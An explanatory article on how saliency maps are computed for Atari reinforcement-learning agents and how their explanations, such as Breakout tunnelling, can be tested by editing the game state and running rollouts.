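# Testing what saliency maps say about Atari agents by editing the game state

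## Atari agents, game states and the question a saliency map leaves open

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a neural network's input that colours each region by its estimated effect on the network's output. Researchers use these maps to explain the behaviour of agents, programs that have learned to play video games. The best-known case comes from the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. When the ball has opened a gap in the wall (a "tunnel"), the map for a trained agent can highlight the gap. An observer who sees this and then watches the ball go through concludes that the agent aims at the tunnel. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) proposed testing such an explanation by changing the game and checking whether it still holds.

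Tunnelling does happen, and it works, which makes the conclusion appealing. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that an agent built at Google DeepMind learned, without being programmed to, to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around the back and knocked out bricks from behind. But quite different rules inside the network could produce play that a person would describe as aiming. For instance, the agent might have learned a run of paddle movements that usually sends the ball to the upper left, whatever bricks are there. To see why it is hard to tell these rules apart with a saliency map, one needs to know what the network receives and what it puts out.

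### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by reward. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent selects an action at each time step and receives a new situation and a reward from its environment, here the game. In Atari games the reward is the change in score. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can specify one action for each situation, or it can give every action a probability and pick one at random according to those probabilities.

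Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Atrey and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, which makes a point scored a hundred steps from now worth about 0.37 of a point scored immediately. With this discount, strategies that take a while to earn points, such as tunnelling, can still be worthwhile.

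*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines two forecasts of the return that recur throughout the literature. The value of a situation, V(s), is the expected return if the agent keeps following its policy from there. The action value or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than the agent's usual play from that point.

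Most of the agents were trained with one of three methods. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns to estimate the Q-value of every available action and, apart from occasional random moves, plays the one with the largest estimate. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy (the "actor") together with a value estimate (the "critic"), and makes an action more probable when its result is better than the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, but removes the incentive to move that probability more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its old value in one round of updates.

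A2C is the synchronous version of an earlier method, A3C, in which many copies of the agent play at once and each updates a shared network at its own pace. Both methods use the critic only for training, so the actor alone determines a trained agent's moves. This matters for interpreting the saliency maps.

### From the screen to an action

An Atari console draws a picture of 210 by 160 pixels, in up to 128 colours, sixty times a second. This is more than the network needs, so in their 2013 paper Mnih and colleagues turned each picture to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They stacked the last four of these frames into a single input. The agent also skips frames, repeating its last action on the ones it skips. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, the early DQN work used one frame in every three or four. At one in four, a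 stack spans about a fifth of a second of play.

The stack lets the agent detect movement. A single frame does not show whether the ball is rising or falling, and the right paddle move depends on that. *Pixel to policy* (2023) reports that a Breakout agent trained without stacked frames was poor at sensing the ball's direction, and that stacking frames improved this.

The stack, then, is the observation: 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, all of them grey levels. It passes first through convolutional layers. Such a layer slides small learned filters across the picture, and each filter yields a grid recording how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. In the usual network, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in code, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and two more layers with 64 filters each condense the result to 64 grids of 7 by 7 cells. These 3,136 numbers go into a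 fully connected layer of 512 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all of them. A last layer then produces one number for each action. (The 2013 original was smaller, with two convolutional layers.)

Each convolutional filter is applied across the whole screen, so it responds to a tunnel on the left of the wall much as it does to one on the right. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 cells, so it must learn to treat the two tunnels alike. Training may have done little to teach it this if most tunnels were on one side.

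The meaning of the final numbers depends on the training method. In a DQN they are Q-values, which are forecasts of return. In an A2C or PPO agent they are logits, raw scores with no unit, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the probability of action i as exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z stands for the logits. If the four actions in Breakout have logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. An actor-critic network usually also outputs the critic's value estimate, computed from the same shared layers.

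The maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) did much to popularise the tunnel reading, but the agents in that paper are an important exception to this picture. They are A3C agents that receive one 80 by 80 frame at a time and use a memory layer (an LSTM) to carry information forward from earlier frames. A map of the current frame leaves out whatever that memory holds. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that this matters, because the memory may contain information such as a ball's velocity.

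### What the game holds and what the agent receives

While Breakout is running, the program stores the ball's position and direction, the paddle's position, which bricks remain, the number of lives left and the score. Together these variables make up the game state, and the program draws the screen from them. Papers in the field often use "state" for the network's input as well, which is unfortunate because the tests of saliency maps depend on the difference between the two.

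The agent receives only the picture. The Atari software that researchers use, which the Farama Foundation maintains, can instead provide the console's entire 128-byte working memory as input. The DQN researchers chose to withhold the internal state because they wanted one network that could learn many games without game-specific information, using the video, the rewards and the list of legal actions, much as a human player would.

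Atrey and colleagues draw a causal chain in which the game state produces the pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, the logits determine an action, and the actions add up over time to behaviour. Each action also changes the game state, which starts the chain again. A person who says "the agent aims at the tunnel" is relating the two ends of this chain, the game state (here, the bricks) and the behaviour. Saliency methods mostly work on the pixels, in the middle of the chain.

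The screen doesn't show everything in the game state. In the DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues call two states "perceptually aliased" when they look the same on the current screen, as with the rising and falling ball. The screen also shows things that are irrelevant to the next move. The printed score doesn't affect play, but if its digits are in the picture, the network can learn to use them. The Farama Foundation warns that the games are entirely deterministic, so an agent could in principle do well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the rest of the screen. An agent that plays nearly the same game every time could use the steadily rising score to track how far into the game it is.

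### The three games

In Breakout, a wall of bricks stands at the top of the screen and the paddle moves along the bottom. According to Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, the reference page for the research version, the player has five lives and four actions: move left, move right, launch the ball, or do nothing. The player loses a life by missing the ball. The point where the ball strikes the paddle affects the angle at which it leaves, so the player has some control over which bricks it hits. A ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall bounces between the ceiling and the top row, scoring repeatedly without the paddle. The rules are the same for left and right, so an agent that understands tunnels in general should find one on the right as useful as its mirror image on the left.

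Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the passages of a grid, trying to cover all of it, while enemies patrol the same passages and kill on contact. Farama Foundation's *Amidar* explains that at one point in the game the enemies turn into chickens, which the player can catch. Two features of the screen matter for the tests: the player appears as a yellow figure, with five enemies that the experimenters can track individually, and the current score is always visible.

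Hugging Face's *Atari Environment* calls Pong "classic two-player tennis". Each side moves a paddle up and down and scores when the other fails to return the ball. The learning agent plays on the right against a fixed program on the left. Greydanus and colleagues describe the movements of both the ball and this opponent as fully deterministic, so the position of one object on the screen can reveal a lot about another.

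### What one might be asking

Methods for making saliency maps differ in how they estimate a region's effect on the network's output. Some compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. Others blur a small patch or paint over an object and record how the output changes. All of them test whether a region affects the output on a particular observation. A map is direct evidence of that effect, but only for the kind of disturbance the method applies.

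What a saliency map shows also depends on which output it explains. Greydanus and colleagues make separate maps for the actor and the critic, and their tunnelling result concerns the critic. In their example, the critic is relatively inactive at first. Twenty frames later, the far left of the brick wall becomes salient in its map and stays so for the next seventy frames. Taken at face value, this means that the critic's forecast of future score depends on that part of the wall. That forecast could be excellent even if the agent does nothing in particular to create the tunnel. The actor and critic share most of their layers, so the same information may well reach the policy too, but the critic's map cannot show whether it does.

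The map also leaves open whether the region changes what the agent does. Take the logits 2, 1, 0 and 0 again, and suppose that blurring a patch of the screen raises the first to 3. The probability of the first action rises from 61% to 81%. An agent that always plays its most probable action would make the same move as before, while one that samples from the probabilities would make it more often. If the blur instead adds 5 to all four logits, the output changes much more but the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. And if two actions are nearly tied, a small change in the output can be enough to swap their order. The brightness of a region is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the choice of action. Aiming the ball at a chosen part of the wall also takes a run of well-timed paddle movements, so one would have to look for it over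 a whole stretch of play.

Even if the gap in the wall affects the agent's moves, the agent may not treat it as the object that a human sees there. The network may respond to the gap as an opening that the ball can pass through, to a dark patch at one fixed spot on the screen, or to the small number of bricks left, which is a sign that the game is far along. When the gap is in its usual place, all of these could produce the same map and the same moves. Atrey and colleagues point out that many human concepts can correspond to the same set of pixels, so a change in the output after a change in the pixels does not show which concept, if any, the network has learned. Putting the gap in an unfamiliar place can help distinguish these explanations. If the agent aims at tunnels, it should start sending the ball to the new gap.

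## How saliency maps are computed for Atari agents

The saliency methods that Atrey and colleagues tested differ in how they change the image. Jacobian saliency is based on a tiny change to each pixel, perturbation saliency blurs a patch, and object saliency paints over a whole object.

### Jacobian saliency

A neural network is a long formula, so one can calculate how fast an output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is a partial derivative, and the Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for every pair of output and pixel. A single backward pass through the network, using the same algorithm that trains it, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all the pixels, so computing the map takes little computation.

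Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the method from image classification and applied it to Atari agents. Their agent was a variant of the DQN whose last layers split into two streams. One stream estimates the value V(s) of the situation and the other estimates the advantage A(s, a) of each action. The network then combines them into Q-values:

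Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

Each stream has its own map:

value map = |∂V(s) / ∂s|

advantage map = |∂A(s, a*) / ∂s|

Here s is the observation and a* is the action with the largest advantage. Each map has one number for each pixel of each frame in the stack. Because of the absolute value, the map does not distinguish pixels that would raise the output from pixels that would lower it. To display the map, Wang and colleagues put it in the red channel of a colour image and put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels.

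For example, in the racing game Enduro, the value map highlights the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the printed score. The advantage map shows little when the road ahead is clear, since steering then makes almost no difference, but lights up when a car is immediately in front. Ordinary actor-critic agents have no advantage stream, so researchers take the derivatives of the logits instead.

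A derivative only describes the effect of very small changes, so the output may depend heavily on whether the ball is there but barely change when one of the ball's pixels gets slightly darker. Greydanus and colleagues found derivative-based maps hard to interpret. They argued that moving a picture in the direction of the gradient tends to produce a picture the game could never show, so the derivatives can reflect changes with no physical meaning.

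### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. Their procedure starts by making a blurred copy A of the current frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a width setting of 3. For a chosen location (i, j), they build a mask M, a smooth bump centred on that location with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The mask controls how the original and the blurred copy are mixed:

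I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Near the centre of the mask, I′ consists mostly of the blurred copy, and far away it is the original frame. The network then processes both I and I′, and the saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits, summed over the actions:

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

For the critic's map, the score is half the squared change in the value estimate, ½ (V − V′)². Greydanus and colleagues computed the score at every fifth pixel in each direction. An 80 by 80 frame has 16 × 16 = 256 such locations, so a single map takes 256 extra runs of the network. They then stretched the grid of scores to the size of the screen and coloured the actor's map blue and the critic's map red.

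The method blurs a patch instead of covering it with a grey square because a square adds a colour and sharp edges that the network may react to. A blur mostly removes information about where things are. In Pong, for example, it spreads out the ball's pixels and gives the policy less precise information about the ball's position. The blur is also broad. A mask that peaks at 1 falls to 0.61 at 5 pixels from the centre and 0.14 at 10 pixels, so when the ball is close to the paddle, a blur centred on either one smears both.

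The method blurs only the current frame, so an object can score low simply because the agent already has the information it needs in memory. To examine this, Greydanus and colleagues also reduced the values in the agent's memory by 1% and measured the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They treated the result as preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

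Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in logits rather than action probabilities because this gave sharper maps.

### A high score without a change of action

Suppose an agent has three actions, with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring a patch on the left changes the logits to 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5. The changes are −0.8, +0.3 and 0, so the patch's score is ½ (0.64 + 0.09 + 0) = 0.365. Blurring a patch on the right lowers all three logits by 1, so its score is ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5.

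| | No blur | Left patch blurred | Right patch blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.3, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.0, −0.5 |
| Action probabilities | 63%, 23%, 14% | 38%, 42%, 19% | 63%, 23%, 14% |
| Preferred action | first | second | first |
| Perturbation saliency | | 0.365 | 1.5 |
| Saliency without the shared shift | | 0.323 | 0 |

On the map, the right patch would be about four times as bright as the left one, although only the left patch affects what the agent does. A simple fix, shown in the last row of the table, is to subtract the average change from each logit's change before squaring. This removes the change shared by all the logits and leaves the part that can affect the probabilities.

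The meaning of the shared part depends on the agent. In an actor-critic agent, it doesn't affect play and training the policy doesn't directly constrain it, so it may mean nothing. In a DQN, whose outputs are Q-values, a shift shared by all actions changes the forecast for the whole situation. Such shifts can easily be much larger than the differences between actions. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, the average gap between the best and second-best action was about 0.04, while the average value of a situation was about 15. If a blur lowered every Q-value by 0.15, or 1% of that average value, the perturbation score would be about 0.2. If it lowered only the best action's Q-value by 0.05, enough to change the choice in an average situation, the score would be about 0.001.

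Puri, Verma and colleagues addressed this in *Explain Your Move* (2020) with a score for one chosen action, known as SARFA. The formula here follows Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. It begins with the drop Δp in the chosen action's softmax probability when part of the picture changes. A second quantity, K, is 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the probabilities of the remaining actions shift relative to one another (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

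S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

K is close to 1 when the disturbance barely changes the relative probabilities of the other actions, and smaller when it changes them more. The score is therefore high for regions that matter specifically to the chosen action. In the example above, the left patch has Δp ≈ 0.24 and K ≈ 0.99, so it scores about 0.39, while the right patch scores zero.

### Object saliency and one number per object

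Blurring a patch ignores the boundaries between objects. Iyer and colleagues proposed object saliency in 2018 to address this. As Atrey and colleagues describe it, the method finds objects by template matching, comparing small stored pictures of the objects with each part of the screen. It then masks an object with the background colour and uses the change in the network's Q-values to score the whole object.

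Object saliency makes the map easier to read, but it restricts what can appear on it. A tunnel in Breakout already has the colour of the background, so painting over it with that colour changes nothing. The method can therefore score the bricks around the tunnel but not the tunnel itself. Blurring does change the tunnel, because it smears the neighbouring bricks into it. Two maps of the same agent may therefore differ at the tunnel only because one was made by painting over objects and the other by blurring.

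All three methods also share a weakness that Atrey and colleagues stress. They alter the pixels without altering the game state, so they can produce screens the game would never draw.

Comparing saliency across many frames requires reducing each map to a few numbers. Atrey and colleagues do this by drawing a box around each object and taking the mean saliency inside it. Their version of the games gives the centre of each object, so they can place the boxes without template matching. Taking the mean keeps large objects from scoring highly just because of their size, but it dilutes a strong effect that comes from a small part of a large object, such as one edge of the brick wall. When two objects are close together, the blur is also wide enough that saliency from one can spill into the other's box.

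### Checking the maps with a planted hint

If an explanation based on a saliency map is wrong, the error could come from the map or from the person who interpreted it. To distinguish the two, researchers have tried to test the maps separately from people's interpretations of them.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps by planting a cue whose importance they knew in advance. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action as a row of bright and dark pixels at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames, which an agent could do well by reading the added pixels and ignoring the game. A control group was trained the same way but with random values in those pixels, so its agents had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers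 could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

In Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, the maps showed high saliency on the hint pixels for agents trained with real hints, but not for the control agents. In an early version of the paper, presented at a 2017 workshop, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that one aim was to validate the maps in a controlled setting.

They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, a control agent or one trained to rely on hint pixels. After watching plain video, 11 students picked the control agent and 15 picked the hint-trained one. After seeing the saliency maps, 18 picked the control agent and 8 picked the hint-trained one. Two thirds of the students had named the ball as the main thing the hint-trained agent used when they saw only the plain video, but after seeing the maps, two thirds named the hint pixels.

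This is good evidence that perturbation maps can reveal a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the task is about. But it is an easy case, because the hint sits in a fixed place away from everything else and gives the answer immediately. A tunnel changes shape during play, borders bricks, and would matter to the agent only as part of a longer plan. Greydanus and colleagues also inferred that the agents relied on the hint from how the agents were trained. They could have measured that reliance directly by giving a trained agent false hints and checking whether it failed.

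### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, and compared five ways of making perturbation maps. Two were SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. A third, occlusion, covers small patches of the picture with a plain colour. The other two, RISE and LIME, are general-purpose methods. RISE dims random parts of the picture many times and averages the results. LIME divides the picture into small segments, removes various combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which segments are present.

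They first tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and after each step drew new maps for 1,000 observations per game. A map that reflects the agent's learning should change a great deal when the weights become random. Most of the maps did, but the blur map changed little when the output layer became random, even though this layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action.

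Huber and colleagues then looked for the cause. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's output, instead of summing the squared changes over all actions, made the map depend far more on the learned weights. This fits the worked example above, in which the sum picked up changes that were irrelevant to the choice. It also suggests that the sum mostly captures how strongly the blur alters the last hidden layer, because a large change there will produce a large total change with almost any set of output weights, learned or random. The criticism applies to the actor's map and to maps of Q-values, but not to the critic's map, which involves no sum over actions because the critic has only one output.

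The second test measured whether the pixels that a map ranks highest are the ones that most affect the output. It starts from a picture that is all black or all random noise and uncovers the original 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the picture), with the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map is right, the output should rise quickly, which makes the area under the curve large. Huber and colleagues ran this test with two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, which mainly reflects how good the situation is. The other was that Q-value minus the average over all actions, an estimate of the advantage, which reflects the choice between actions. For comparison, they scored maps made of random numbers.

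| Game, output and starting picture | Blur | Occlusion | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 0.66 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 0.15 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, noise | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, noise | −0.03 | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.04 | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
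| Breakout, advantage, black | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Breakout, Q-value, noise | −1.01 | −0.72 | −3.19 | −2.21 |
| Breakout, advantage, noise | −1.52 | −0.42 | −0.92 | −0.76 |

Higher numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a row. They can be negative because some agents give negative values to a largely hidden screen. The blur map beats the random map in six of the eight rows, often by a small margin. No method is best in every row, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps did better than all the methods in the main comparison when the test started from noise and measured the advantage. The standard deviations are also large, and largest in Breakout, where the blur map has a mean of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 4.2 in the first row. A map that is informative on average can therefore be poor on a particular frame, which matters because explanations of agents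 often rely on a handful of frames.

The results also depend heavily on the type of disturbance. The SARFA maps in the table come from covering circles with black. When Huber and colleagues switched to blurring, the advantage score for Ms. Pac-Man fell from 1.70 to 0.23 on the test that starts from black, and rose from −0.74 to 1.12 on the test that starts from noise. So the test partly measures whether the map and the test disturb the picture in a similar way. Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 combinations of settings without finding one that worked well throughout. They conclude that no method identifies the most relevant region in general. Each one shows which regions matter for a certain output under a certain disturbance.

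For example, in their Ms. Pac-Man maps, most methods frequently highlighted the printed score, but none of the SARFA maps they inspected did. The score indicates how well the game is going, so it can help a network forecast future reward. Someone who saw only an occlusion map could easily conclude that the score influences the agent's moves, when the map may only reflect the forecast.

### Following saliency through training

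Earlier researchers mostly made maps for a few frames of a trained agent's play and interpreted them by eye. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues instead measured how saliency moves between objects throughout training, and compared the results with the agent's behaviour. They call the share of saliency that falls on an object the agent's "attention" to it.

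They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the network's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. The total stays the same at every step. For each frame they find the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance, trace each of these units back to the pixels, and add up the relevance of the pixels that belong to each object. An object o then has the score

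h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾

where Rₖ is the relevance of hidden unit k to the output and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance of the object's pixels to that unit. If two units have relevance 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels have relevance 0.5 to the first and 0.2 to the second, then the ball scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 on that frame. Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 labelled frames throughout training, so any change in the scores has to come from the network.

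The score is a sum over pixels, so it tends to favour large objects, unlike the mean over a box. A brick wall can outscore a ball because it covers more of the screen. This makes it risky to rank objects by score within one agent. Comparing the same object across agents is safer, since the wall is equally large for all of them.

Beylier and colleagues designed a Pong game with two balls and rewarded one group of agents for returning only the first ball and another for returning the second as well. The saliency scores separated the two groups almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation). When agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly went for the one with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents that got no reward for the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes played it. In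 a separate task with a simulated human arm, agents that had to press buttons in shifting positions had more saliency on the buttons than agents whose buttons did not move.

The Atari experiments used ten agents trained with each of four methods: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle in all the agents, before their results improved noticeably. The bricks' share of saliency later rose to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. Saliency also differed clearly between training methods in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The main patterns reappeared with three other kinds of saliency map, including perturbation saliency.

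Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in saliency between the methods thus matched a difference in how well they coped with the change. But the A2C and PPO agents lost almost no reward even though the bricks had a 20% share of their saliency, so a moderate score does not necessarily mean that an agent's play depends on the object's appearance. And because every brick changed colour, the experiment cannot show whether an agent looks for a gap in the bricks or responds to the bricks as a whole.

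## Turning a highlighted region into a hypothesis that can fail

Early work on Atari agents rarely included experiments like the recolouring of the bricks, which compare a saliency map with the agent's response to a change in the game. To count them, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of map: Jacobian, perturbation, object and attention saliency. (An attention saliency map displays the weights that a built-in component of some networks gives to different parts of the picture.) In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents.

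| | Jacobian | Perturbation | Object | Attention | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims found | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Claims that infer what the agent has learned | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Claims backed by a further experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat a bright region as what the agent is focusing on. Forty (87%) also infer what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does, and only three of the 46 (7%) come with a further experiment.

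The sample is small and lopsided. A single paper by Yang and colleagues supplied 17 of the claims and Greydanus and colleagues supplied 8, so more than half of the total reflects the habits of two research groups. The three tested claims are also borderline cases. Annasamy and Sycara (2018) made two of them in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, where they got their hypotheses mainly from pictures reconstructed from inside the network. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) made the third in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they generated new game screens and called their approach "fundamentally different" from saliency methods. On a strict reading, the survey may not contain any case in which researchers read an explanation off an ordinary saliency map and then tested it.

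A search found no newer count from 2025 or 2026. The closest figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which estimates that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI report evidence from a human evaluation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers routinely evaluate explanations of agents without people, or ask people only for subjective ratings such as confidence. But even a good user study mostly measures whether an explanation helps people, and people can find an explanation helpful when it is wrong about the agent.

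### Why most of the claims could not fail

Atrey and colleagues name three faults in how researchers used the maps, one of which is subjectivity. No saliency method defines a concept such as "aiming" or provides a way to measure it, so the interpretation is left to the viewer. In the racing game Enduro, for example, Yang and colleagues saw saliency move from the cars to the counter when the agent was 13 cars short of its target, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another viewer could look at the same map and decide, consistently with what it shows, that the agent was checking its progress, or that the network's forecast of reward depends on the counter near the end.

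Another fault is unfalsifiability, meaning that no conceivable observation could show a claim to be false. Atrey and colleagues take an example from *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), which describes a diver in the submarine game Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". It is unclear what behavior would show that the agent had not mistaken the diver for an enemy.

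The remaining fault is cognitive bias. People make sense of games by sorting things into kinds and looking for causes, so they expect a bright region to match a concept the agent has learned, and a pattern among bright regions to match a behaviour. When Greydanus and colleagues watched their Space Invaders agent without maps, they could not tell whether it was firing at dense groups of aliens or aiming at individual ones. In the maps, an alien lit up for the actor, the agent shot at it, and the alien then lit up for the critic. They concluded that the agent had learned "a sophisticated aiming strategy". They may be right, but an agent that fires whenever an alien is overhead could produce a similar sequence.

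People also came up with many of the explanations after looking at a saliency map. The same map can't be used to test an explanation that was chosen to fit it.

### The template

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in one form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

X is a set of things a person can identify in the picture, such as the bricks in Breakout. R is something the network has learned to compute from the pixels, such as whether a tunnel is partly complete. B is a pattern of actions over many frames, such as moving the paddle so that the ball goes towards the tunnel. The arrow stands for the researcher's inference, which may be mistaken because X can be salient even when the agent has learned nothing like R. Atrey and colleagues used the template for three hypotheses of their own, one about the tunnel in Breakout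 and two about the score display and nearby enemies in Amidar.

A picture edit changes the pixels but leaves the game state as it was, while a state edit changes the game state so that the game draws a matching screen. A rollout is a stretch of play by the agent from a given starting state.

| Test | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make more maps, on other frames or with another method | X is reliably salient | Whether X matters to the agent's play |
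| Record X, saliency and actions during ordinary play | B happens, or happens together with X | What causes B |
| Edit the picture and compare the network's outputs | The pixels that show X affect the next action | Whether the network treats those pixels as X |
| Edit the state and make a new map | Saliency follows X, as it should if R concerns X | Whether B depends on R |
| Edit the state and run a rollout | B depends on X | Which of several possible representations produces B |

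Researchers can't observe R directly with any of these tests, so they have to test its consequences. Atrey and colleagues reason that because a trained network no longer changes, its representation of a concept should respond the same way wherever the concept appears. If R concerns tunnels, the saliency should move when the tunnel moves. This assumes that the map registers R equally well in both places, and the comparisons by Huber and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. A rollout doesn't require that assumption, but agents with quite different representations can behave alike.

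Zahavy and colleagues suggested another test, in which a new agent is trained without seeing the score, because the score pixels were salient in Breakout. The game has two walls of bricks, worth 448 points each, and the second looks the same as the first except that the displayed score is higher. The best agents at the time scored around 450 of the 896 points, which suggested that they could not cope with the second wall. If the new agent did better, this would show that the score display interferes with learning, but it would not test the original agent. To do that, an experimenter could set the displayed score back to zero when the second wall appears. If the score was the obstacle, the original agent should then play about as well as it did on the first wall.

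### The diver "misunderstood as an enemy"

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers while the oxygen runs down. Surfacing with at least one diver refills the oxygen, but the player loses a life by surfacing with none. Six divers earn a bonus. Zahavy and colleagues illustrated their claim with Jacobian maps of three frames in which a diver was available. In one, the diver was salient and the agent was shooting at it. In another, both the diver and an enemy were salient. In the third, the diver was not salient.

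They had other evidence that the agent made little of divers. It never collected more than two, and its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board. But it had also learned not to surface completely without a diver, and the activity in its last hidden layer differed depending on whether it was carrying one. So the agent had learned something about divers, and "misunderstood" has to mean something more specific. One possible version is:

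{diver} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a single representation for divers and enemies}, resulting in {shooting at divers and dodging them as it does enemies}

To test this, an experimenter could stop the game when an enemy is approaching at the submarine's depth and make three versions of the state. The first keeps the enemy, the second replaces it with a diver at the same position and speed, and the third leaves the water empty. The agent then plays on from each version for a second or two, and the experimenter repeats this from, say, 100 starting states.

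The claim predicts that the agent will shoot at the diver and dodge it about as often as it does the enemy. Suppose it fires in 80 of the 100 rollouts with the enemy and in 30 with empty water. Firing in about 80 with the diver would be consistent with the claim, while firing in about 30 would refute it, because the agent fires that often with nothing there. Dodging has to match too, because an agent that fires at both but steers away from enemies and into divers does distinguish them. It may shoot at divers only because it has never lost anything by doing so.

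### The Pong agent that attends to its own paddle

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From video without saliency maps, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the maps. As the ball approached, little besides the agent's own paddle was salient, and once the agent had played the shot, the saliency centred on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploits the game's determinism, and had overfitted to this opponent.

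The observation about the paddle only supplies X, and the survey lists it as a claim without an explanation. R and B have to come from the conclusion:

{own paddle, but not the ball} is salient as the ball approaches ⟹ the agent has learned {a fixed routine of paddle movements}, resulting in {making the usual movements wherever the ball is going}

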